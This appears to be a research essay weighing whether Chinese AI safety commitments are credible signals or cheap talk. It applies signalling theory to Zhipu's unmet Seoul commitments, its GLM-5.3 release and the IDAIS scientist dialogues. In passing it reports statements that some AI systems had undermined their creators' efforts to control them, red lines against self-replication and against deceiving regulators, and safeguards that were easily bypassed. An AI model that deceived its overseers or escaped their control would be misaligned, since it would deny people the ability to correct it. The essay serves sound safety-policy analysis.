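# Are Chinese AI safety commitments credible signals or cheap talk?

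## What separates a credible signal from cheap talk

Since 2023, Chinese companies, scientists and officials have warned in public that advanced AI could be dangerous, and many of them have promised to act. They have warned about AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Some of the promises are fairly specific, such as those Chinese companies made in connection with an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Others are only a sentence in a speech. Foreigners, especially American officials, have to decide how seriously to take these promises, and they disagree sharply.

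Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in its general form since the 1970s. They distinguish cheap talk, a statement the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking, from a costly signal, an act that is worthwhile for a serious actor but not for an unserious one. Cheap talk can still be true, and sometimes a listener should believe it. A costly act is not evidence of seriousness if unserious actors would do it too.

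Each side's beliefs about the other matter because they alone can make AI development more dangerous. A government that thinks its rival is indifferent to catastrophe sees little gain in being careful, since it expects the rival to build the dangerous system first anyway. If the rival thinks the same, both hurry. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) note that governments frightened by American progress might develop and deploy AI more and more recklessly to keep up.

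The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose work Jack Snyder surveyed in *Robert Jervis* (2000), used Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt to show how states that mainly want security can still end up in an arms race. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) assigns payoffs to the hunt. Two hunters who both go after the stag get 9 each, and two who both hunt rabbits get 7 each. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the one hunting rabbits gets 8. If p is the chance that the other hunter goes after the stag, hunting stag yields 9p on average and hunting rabbits yields 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, so the stag is the better choice only if p is above 7/8. Both hunters would prefer to hunt the stag together, but each will hunt rabbits if they see a 15% chance that the other will. If careful AI development resembles hunting the stag (nobody has measured the payoffs), a reassurance that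 the other side can believe is very valuable.

### When free statements carry information

Farrell and Rabin think a speaker can have reason to avoid lying even when a lie carries no direct penalty, because listeners act on what they hear, and a misled listener may do something that hurts the speaker too. They consider the usual complaint about cheap talk, that speakers have no such reason, to be confused.

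Their example is a firm that wants to put a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high and miserable in the demanding job when it is low, the firm can ask her about her ability, because she has no reason to lie. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and the firm cannot easily monitor her work. Sally then wants that job whatever her ability, so she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from the claim.

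Most real cases lie somewhere between. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who wants to exaggerate somewhat, and found that the sender can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Suppose an AI company's real concern about catastrophe lies somewhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the company would like a regulator to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. The regulator knows this. The company can't credibly report a precise figure, because the regulator would subtract the 0.1 and the company would then exaggerate more. But on the textbook assumption that both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, it can credibly report whether its concern is above or below 0.3. A company at exactly 0.3 would like the regulator to believe 0.4, which is equally far from the middle of the lower range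 (0.15) and the middle of the upper one (0.65), so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, it can't credibly report even this much.

A vague safety statement is not proof of bad faith, because an honest speaker may be unable to convey anything more precise. When everyone wants to look concerned, admitting low concern gives readers a more precise idea of the speaker's actual views than claiming high concern does.

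How much cheap talk can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, it never carries information, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. An American who sees AI purely as a contest for primacy should therefore ignore Chinese safety talk, while one who thinks both countries would suffer from an engineered pandemic or a runaway system should give it some weight. So part of the disagreement over Chinese statements is about shared interests, and reading the statements more closely won't settle that part. Cheap talk can be informative even between adversaries. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models states in a crisis and shows that an adversary's cheap talk can change beliefs about its intentions, and that wars can start because a determined state chose not to reveal intentions it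 could have communicated.

Promises are harder to judge than reports because they concern what the speaker will do later. Farrell and Rabin give a listener two tests. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. If a friend who wants to eat with you says "I am going to the Italian restaurant", the message passes both tests.

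"I will hunt stag" passes only one of the two tests. A hunter who thinks the other believes her will hunt stag, because 9 beats 8. But a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, because 8 beats 7. Similarly, when a company or government offers to slow down if its rivals do, it may mean to race and still want its rivals to be careful. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk does nothing in such a game. Farrell and Rabin found his argument forceful but still suspected that talk would help the hunters a good deal. They point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, even though an invitation to collude has the same defect, and that experiments generally support the law's assumption that such talk can work. If racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, however, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise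 of restraint fails both tests.

### What makes a signal costly

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks how an employer can identify able applicants when it cannot observe ability before hiring. In its numerical example, less able applicants are worth 1 to the employer and able applicants are worth 2, regardless of schooling. But y units of schooling cost the less able y and the able only y/2. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everybody else, the less able will not get y* units if 1 > 2 − y*, and the able will if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. Outside that range, the employer cannot use schooling to tell the groups apart, because both get y* units if y* is lower and neither does if it is higher.

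Schooling separates more able applicants from less able ones because it is harder for the less able. Expense alone would not separate them. In general, a signal is credible when the benefit of being believed makes it worth sending for a serious actor but not for an unserious one.

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to an AI company, perhaps because foreign customers then trust it. Delaying a model for three months of safety tests costs a company that is serious about safety 4, since it wanted most of those tests anyway. The same delay costs an indifferent company 15, since it only loses sales. The serious company runs the tests and gains 6, while the indifferent one skips them because it would lose 5. If being believed is worth 20 instead, both companies run the tests and an outsider can no longer tell them apart, even though the delay costs each of them the same as before.

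This is a real difficulty with AI because the prize may be enormous. Patell and Guest call it the power shift problem. A state that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals could accept almost any sacrifice today to look restrained, and then do as it likes. They also describe a type shift problem. Governments and their aims change, so a promise that is sincere when a leader makes it may be abandoned a few years later. They are writing about American promises, but their reasoning isn't specific to the United States.

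*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a state's leaders can make a signal credible. They can sink costs, which means giving up something now that they cannot recover. Fearon's example is mobilising troops; an AI company might commit money or staff time, or delay a release. Or they can tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer consequences later if they break their word, typically from an angry public at home. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the logic ruling out bluffing in the models does not always operate in actual cases, and calls this a puzzle.

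Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these distinctions gives four types. The two new ones are installment costs, which the sender must keep incurring in future, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs now but can partly recover by keeping its word. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

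| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct matter? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only for a broken promise | Policy statements; votes in multilateral bodies; public commitments to test models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
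| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: keeping the promise offsets some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret; help in developing standards |

Small costs seem to add little credibility to a signal. In Quek's experiments, people found a low-cost signal no more credible than a free one when the cost was sunk, tied or paid in instalments, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs were the exception and raised credibility even when they were low.

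CSET classifies policy statements as tied-hands signals, which is somewhat questionable. A statement ties a speaker's hands only if somebody will notice and punish a breach. China has no competitive national elections and its press is censored, so the punishment for breaking an AI promise would have to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator's penalty, the loss of foreign customers or a superior's displeasure. Without any such punishment, a public commitment is still cheap talk. Democracies have this problem too. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

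Actors also provide evidence unintentionally. In 1970 Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can send at little cost, from indices, which by Snyder's account are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. (Spence borrowed the terms but changed their meanings. In *Job Market Signaling*, an index is a trait that a person cannot change, such as age, and schooling counts as a signal despite its cost.) For an AI company, candidates for an index include how it divides its computing power between safety work and everything else, and whom it hires. For a ministry, they include what it tells its own subordinates in documents not written for foreigners. These can reveal more than any declaration in English, but they are harder to observe, and an actor that knows foreigners are watching an index may start to manipulate it.

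*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a developer can send a signal without performing the action that should lie behind it. Many safety gestures are weak because they are easy to fake. A safety framework, for example, states which risks a developer tests for, which thresholds it will not cross and what it does near them. A developer can publish one without running a single test, but a test that an outsider has repeated is harder to fake.

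### How far a message should move a listener

In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain Chinese AI company is serious about preventing catastrophe. The company then publishes a statement of concern. The analyst estimates that 95% of serious companies would publish one, and that 85% of unserious companies would too, since it is free publicity. Among 1,000 such companies, 285 of the 300 serious ones and 595 of the 700 unserious ones would publish. Serious companies would account for 285 of the 880 statements, so the analyst should raise the estimated chance that this company is serious from 30% to about 32%.

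Suppose instead that the company does something costly, which 60% of serious companies and 10% of unserious ones would do. Then 180 serious companies and 70 unserious ones act, and the estimated chance that the company is serious rises to 180 out of 250, or 72%.

Both the statement and the act moved the analyst's estimate in the right direction, but the statement moved it very little. Five fully independent statements would bring the estimate to about 43%, still far below where the single act brought it. Five companies that sign a text drafted by one industry body are far from independent, so their signatures would move the estimate less than that.

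When nearly every company publishes a safety statement, an analyst can learn more from the absence of a statement than from its presence. Only 120 of the 1,000 companies publish nothing, and 15 of those are serious, so the analyst should lower the estimated probability that a company is serious from 30% to 12.5% if it publishes nothing.

The estimate depends heavily on the share of unserious companies that would have done the same thing, and that share is a guess about motives. Had the analyst put it at 40% for the costly act instead of 10%, the estimate would have risen only to 39%. The estimate also depends on the starting point. With the original figures, someone who began at 5% would end at 24% after seeing the act, and someone who began at 60% would end at 90%. These two people could recommend opposite policies even if they agreed about every piece of evidence. They would probably disagree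 about the evidence too, since one of Jervis's main findings, as Snyder describes it, is that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see.

### Who is speaking, and about what

Asking whether a commitment is credible can mean asking whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker would give something up to act on it, or whether the speaker can make the companies or the state comply. Arguments about China often shift from one of these questions to another. A professor may sincerely fear loss of control but be unable to delay any company's model by even a day. Proof of the professor's sincerity is not evidence that a regulator who could stop a release with a phone call also fears catastrophe.

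The kind of speaker therefore matters a good deal, and China has roughly five kinds. Scientists, such as the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao at Tsinghua University, can stake their reputations and advise officials, but they have no authority outside their own laboratories. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek can bind themselves, as far as the state and their competitors allow. They also sell products, so they have a reason to look responsible whether or not they are.

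Statements from state-backed institutes are the hardest to interpret. A warning from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which has government support and does technical research, might reflect official thinking, its researchers' views or a bid for funding. Institutes also cannot order companies to do anything, whereas ministries and regulators can. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the internet and much of AI, writes rules that companies must obey, though its duties include censorship as well as keeping technology safe. Xi Jinping and the small group of leaders around him can give orders to everyone below them, but no court or electorate constrains them. An order from Xi may determine what Chinese companies do but still leave foreign governments with no way to hold China to it.

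The people on this list who are freest to explain exactly what frightens them mostly have the least authority to act. A leader's speech tends to contain only one general sentence on the subject, but that sentence may matter more in practice than a long scientific paper because officials treat it as an instruction.

Translation can also mislead readers, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers usually, though not always consistently, use "safety" for preventing unintentional harm by AI systems and "security" for protection against attackers. *Anquan* covers both, and in official use it also includes political security, which means above all the security of Communist Party rule. A ministry that promises to strengthen AI *anquan* might mean testing whether models help with biological weapons, preventing data leaks, or making sure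 that chatbots do not criticise the Party. All of these policies exist and cost money, so a reader could wrongly take an expensive, well-enforced *anquan* measure as evidence of concern about catastrophe. A document is much less ambiguous when it names the risk, for example by using *shikong* (失控), the separate Chinese word for loss of control.

Four questions put these ideas to work on any particular statement or act:

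1. Who spoke, and whom can they bind? A promise reaches only as far as the speaker's authority, however sincere the speaker may be.
2. What did it cost? The price may be money, staff time, a delayed release or a penalty that somebody would really impose for a broken promise.
3. Would an indifferent actor have done the same? If the law already required the step, or if it was good for sales, it reveals little about concern for catastrophe.
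4. Can outsiders see the follow-through? A published test result that others can reproduce allows a check on the promise, and a private assurance does not.

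## Chinese companies and the 2024 Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a list of voluntary promises. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories included most of the American companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, which grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University and uses the name Z.ai abroad.

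The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), includes a statement from Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng. Zhang wrote that advanced AI brings a "crucial responsibility" to ensure safety, but he did not name a danger or anything Zhipu would refuse to build. The commitments Zhipu signed were much more demanding than his statement.

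### Who signed and who stayed out

Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. When Singer wrote, Zhipu ranked third in China among companies that provide language models to businesses.

The other Chinese companies may have stayed away because red lines could have looked like overregulation. According to Singer, the Chinese government was worried about the lasting effects of its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years and wanted to show that it welcomed AI. Singer suggests this as a reason why a domestic pledge from December 2024 puts less weight on red lines than the Seoul text does, but it would explain reluctance to sign in Seoul equally well. The companies may also have been reluctant because two foreign governments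 ran the event. Singer observes that policy ideas in China last longer when officials can trace them to Chinese roots.

Two more Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025, the week before the next summit, in Paris. The update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only that "additional organisations" signed that day, but MLex (2025) identified them as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. They brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese.

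DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments. They are the four developers whose models Singer cited as evidence that China had reached the frontier, so the commitments never covered the companies that mattered most. Singer had hoped many more Chinese companies would sign in Paris.

### What the text requires

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, requires a company to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company must also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It must describe the safeguards that will keep the risk below the thresholds and what it will do if those safeguards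 fail. If no safeguard is good enough, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and then finds in testing that its new model can do this. It may train the model to refuse such requests and test whether people can get around the refusals. If they can, the company has to withhold the model or stop developing it.

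Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the February 2025 summit in France. Looser promises included working towards sharing information, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

The commitments give companies wide discretion. Companies choose their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. They can change their approach if they publicly explain why, and they can keep details private if publication would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that they don't apply to it yet.

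The commitments do not provide for an inspector or a penalty. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, welcomed them in the British press release and added that regulation would have to accompany them. One promise is unusually easy to check, though, because anyone can see whether and when a company has published a framework.

### The missed deadline

Eight months after the deadline, no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, according to Elmgren, Singer and Guest's *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, October 2025).

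Zhipu had the least excuse, since it signed almost nine months before the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only days before the summit, and the text gave late signatories no extra time. They must have either had a framework nearly ready or expected to be late, and eight months later it was clear that they had not been close to finishing one. By then, all three companies could also have worked from the detailed framework for managing frontier risks published in July 2025 by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

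The same article describes worldwide compliance as "patchy", which means that some of the 17 non-Chinese signatories had also broken their promises. Others had little new to do by the deadline. OpenAI, for example, had already adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023.

The failure of all three Chinese companies is stronger evidence that nationality mattered if failure was less common among the other signatories. If half of the others had failed, three companies with the same failure rate would all fail by chance one time in eight, so nationality might have nothing to do with it. If 30% had failed, this would happen about one time in 37, and it would be reasonable to suspect that something about Chinese companies, or the pressures on them, made compliance less likely. Three companies are a small sample either way, and all three are start-ups, while several of the other signatories are among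 the largest companies in the world.

### Tang Jie's letter

Zhipu has grown much larger since the deadline and its models much more capable, so its safety promises matter more. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. On 16 June it released GLM-5.2 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters, after which Zhipu cannot withdraw the model or enforce safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its cyberattack and defence abilities were similar to those of an Anthropic model released four months earlier. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed and found that they allowed help with developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

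CAISI finished that assessment on 8 July. Three days later Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, issued a letter titled "The great wave has come". The letter was nominally internal, but Tang addressed it to partners who care about the future of AI as well as to staff, and Wallstreetcn's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) reproduced the full text the same day. Tang announced a two-year programme with four "engines": AI that works on very long tasks, large groups of autonomous agents, AI that trains itself, and "extreme safety governance". He singled out safety as the engine to emphasise most.

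The letter is more specific about safety than Zhang's 2024 statement. Tang wrote that work on superintelligence and on keeping it aligned with human aims must advance together, and that this was urgent because a leading foreign company had held back its best model over the risks. Tang said Zhipu would commit resources on the scale of ten billion to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's decisions to the computations inside it. Tang did not specify the currency. If it was yuan, the commitment is almost six times the 1.7 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue that Zhipu's model platform had reached by March 2026.

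Tang uses "safety" partly in the broad official sense of *anquan*. Tang wrote that AI must serve national strategy and that Zhipu builds national laws and social norms into its models' values, which in China would include political limits on their output. Interpretability is harder to dismiss as safety in that sense, because a censor has little need to know which neurons produced a sentence.

The same letter commits Zhipu to building systems that could make loss of control more likely. Under the third engine, AI would rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox so that it could improve faster than human engineers could improve it. Tang called speed the most important thing in the era of large models and ended by saying that failing to reach the summit is failure. The letter does not mention the Seoul commitments, a threshold, or any result that would make Zhipu stop. If Zhipu had followed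 the Seoul text, Tang could have cited a threshold for self-improving AI.

The letter may also have had a commercial motive. Zhipu's market value had fallen from about HK$1 trillion to about HK$730 billion after early investors became free to sell. The Huxiu commentary *智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* ("Zhipu is afraid of becoming the next MiniMax", 2026) argues that Tang wanted investors to value Zhipu for its chance of building human-level AI, because they would pay less for an ordinary software company. This explains the huge research programme well but the emphasis on safety less well, since Tang could have impressed investors with self-training AI alone. Still, a company's warning about superintelligence does suggest that it expects to build one.

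MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had written their own letter the day before, after a much worse fall in the share price. Ke (2026) reports in *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布* that Yan promised to take no pay until MiniMax achieves artificial general intelligence. Yan also promised to give personal shares worth 4% of the company to its long-term staff over four years and another 1% to support open-source developers. These promises don't concern safety, but an outsider could check them far more easily than Tang's ten billion, because a salary would appear in the accounts, while "resources" for interpretability could include computers that Zhipu would have bought anyway.

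Tang also argued that real safety comes from building and supervising AI in the open, and that a few rule-makers should not be able to take frontier AI away from everyone else. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) notes that Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, so Tang may have been addressing Chinese officials as much as American companies. Openness does have safety benefits. For example, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails stopped American models from helping. But a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them if the model proves unsafe, so a threshold matters more for Zhipu than for a company that can switch its model off.

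### The release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu faced that decision within weeks. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay the public release of the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments while Zhipu tested and strengthened its safeguards.

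Zhipu wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that cyber ability grew "faster than we expected". Zhipu had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so the surprise was presumably the pace. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from further training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks on real vulnerabilities, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, against 78.0 for the best American model in the comparison. On CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 and came first. That result makes it hard for Zhipu to argue that the model was too far behind the frontier for the Seoul commitments to apply, at least on cyberattacks.

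*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. The report also describes three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. The first two protect the service that Zhipu runs, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them and try to train the refusals away. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

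Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 anyway, under a licence that allows almost any use. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past the safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Zhipu's temporary precautions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploiting security flaws.

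| What the Seoul text requires | What Zhipu did with GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | Ran cyber benchmarks and spent two weeks on safety tests with security partners |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Gave none in the model card |
| Show that safeguards keep risk below the thresholds | Described three layers of protection, but gave no results for them in the model card |
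| Withhold the model if safeguards cannot do this | Delayed the weights for two weeks, then released them |

Zhipu did not ignore the danger. It noticed an unexpected ability, told the public and delayed the release. But it set the length of the delay when it announced the model, and under the Seoul text the release should have depended on what the tests found.

### The four questions

Zhang and Tang can bind Zhipu, and the leaders of MiniMax and 01.AI can bind their own companies, but none of them has authority over DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Chinese state can overrule all of them. The limits on foreign access that Beijing was considering in July 2026 could have kept a model like GLM-5.3 in China even if Zhipu wanted to release it abroad. Britain and South Korea announced the commitments but cannot enforce them.

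Signing cost no money and put Zhipu's name beside Google's and OpenAI's in a government announcement, though it may have carried some political risk at home. Missing the deadline doesn't seem to have hurt the company. Zhipu sold shares to the public eleven months after the deadline, and by June 2026 its market value was about ten times what it had been soon after the listing. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but there is no sign that the missing framework deterred them. The two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was a small sunk cost, and people in Quek's experiments found small sunk costs no more credible than cheap talk.

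Signing is evidence that a company cares about safety only if an indifferent company would have been less likely to sign. MiniMax and 01.AI signed days before a deadline that they then missed, which is what one would expect of companies that wanted the publicity and did not take the promise seriously. Zhipu's signature is slightly better evidence, because if signing had looked useful and without drawbacks in May 2024, more of the Chinese companies that the organisers approached would probably have signed. Zhipu may have cared more about safety than the others did, or only more about its reputation abroad. Its delay of GLM-5.3 is similarly ambiguous. No other Chinese laboratory is known to have done the same before, but warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it, and Zhipu promoted the model to defenders on the same day.

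Outsiders could easily see that the companies had missed the deadline, but they cannot tell whether Zhipu kept its more important promise, not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot control. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Neither Tang's letter nor the GLM-5.3 model card contains a threshold, so neither Zhipu nor anyone else can use them to show whether the release broke that promise.

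## Statements by Chinese scientists in international dialogues

Chinese scientists have described the dangers of advanced AI far more explicitly than Chinese companies have. Many of their best-known warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western experts agree on a joint statement. The five meetings since October 2023 took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford, then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Beijing meeting produced a list of things that no AI system should do. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed it ten weeks before the company signed the Seoul commitments.

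### How the dialogues work

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the event with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), gives the purpose as preventing worst-case outcomes, including human extinction, so anyone who thought such outcomes were fantasy had little reason to attend.

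The Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, started as a project inside FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The dialogues' site, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, states that the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs but does not name the forum's funders. Two state-backed Chinese institutions, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, were partners in the 2025 meeting.

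Fynn Heide, one of the forum's founders, had already co-written a guide to running such events. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on research into track II diplomacy, in which people from rival countries talk without representing their governments. IDAIS works in much the same way. In Beijing, the participants spent the first day comparing research plans and possible regulations, and wrote the statement from those discussions. On the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The Venice meeting also ended with a presentation to policymakers.

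People sign under their own names and job titles, and the texts don't commit their employers to anything. Participants who dislike a text can decline to sign it. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent participant in the Shanghai dialogue, but IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two of the laboratory's researchers as signatories and not Zhou. This may have an ordinary explanation, but it is also what one would expect if signing were riskier for the head of a state-backed laboratory than for its staff.

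### From Ditchley to London

The Ditchley statement warned that future AI systems might escape human control and that AI might pose an existential risk. It also said that users could already get around developers' safety filters easily. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces a call for governments to "rein in reckless competition" and create an international process for coordinating on advanced AI. The text gave little detail about what that process would do.

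Five months later, in March 2024, the Beijing meeting supplied some. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits and describes the list as incomplete:

1. No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. This covers building a new system of similar or greater ability as well as making an exact copy.
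2. No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines, or how likely it is to do so.

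Enforcing the other lines depends on the fifth, because a test for weapons knowledge is of little use if the model can hide that knowledge. The second would be the hardest to enforce, because nobody has a measure of "unduly".

The statement also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, and countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. The signatories asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

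Zhipu's plans may conflict with the first red line. Zhang Peng signed it, and the company's founder, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement, which asks developers to prove to their national authorities that they will not cross lines like these. Yet in a July 2026 letter, Tang promised AI that rewrites its own code. Even if Zhipu's engineers approve the work and confine it to a secure sandbox, the red line also requires human assistance, which is hard to reconcile with a system meant to outpace human engineers.

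Verification became a main theme at the IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and let independent auditors examine it. A state could also forbid further training until independent experts had approved the safety case. After release, automated checks would shut the model down if it operated outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

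The Venice text also calls for methods that would let states check one another, such as outside audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories hoped that governments could eventually use these methods to verify each other's declarations of large training runs. A scientist who only wanted to make China look responsible could have left this out. The Chinese signatories accepted in principle that foreigners should be able to test Chinese claims, although the passage is about future research and does not call for anyone to open a data centre now.

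The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 focused on deception by AI systems. In their statement, the participants said that some existing systems had already shown the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. According to the organisers, the participants called for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release, systems designed to be safe from the start, and red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

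In April 2026 the fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London, turned to terrorists, criminals and other non-state attackers. The full statement, published in Chinese and English in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicts that people with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. It says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. It also asks governments and developers to agree, "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on levels of cyber ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. For biology, it proposes graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, so that developers don't make the most serious judgements alone.

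Loss of control was the main subject in Shanghai, but in London it appears mostly as a warning about what may come later. In 2024 the signatories drew a red line against any AI system being able to carry out a seriously harmful cyberattack on its own. By 2026 they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and they proposed early access for defenders, identity checks and delay. This response was probably realistic, but it also shows how little the 2024 red line had restrained anyone.

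The Chinese and English versions are nearly the same. Both include the demand for a legal compact, and the Chinese uses the word *shikong* for loss of control, so the ambiguity of *anquan* matters less here than in most official documents. The differences appear to be mistakes. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

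### Who the Chinese signatories are

Four people from Chinese institutions signed the Ditchley statement, and thirteen signed the Beijing statement. A few of them have returned to the dialogues repeatedly, and some of these also have access to government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, often as advisers to senior Party leaders.

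| Signatory | Main posts | Links to the state | Statements signed, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
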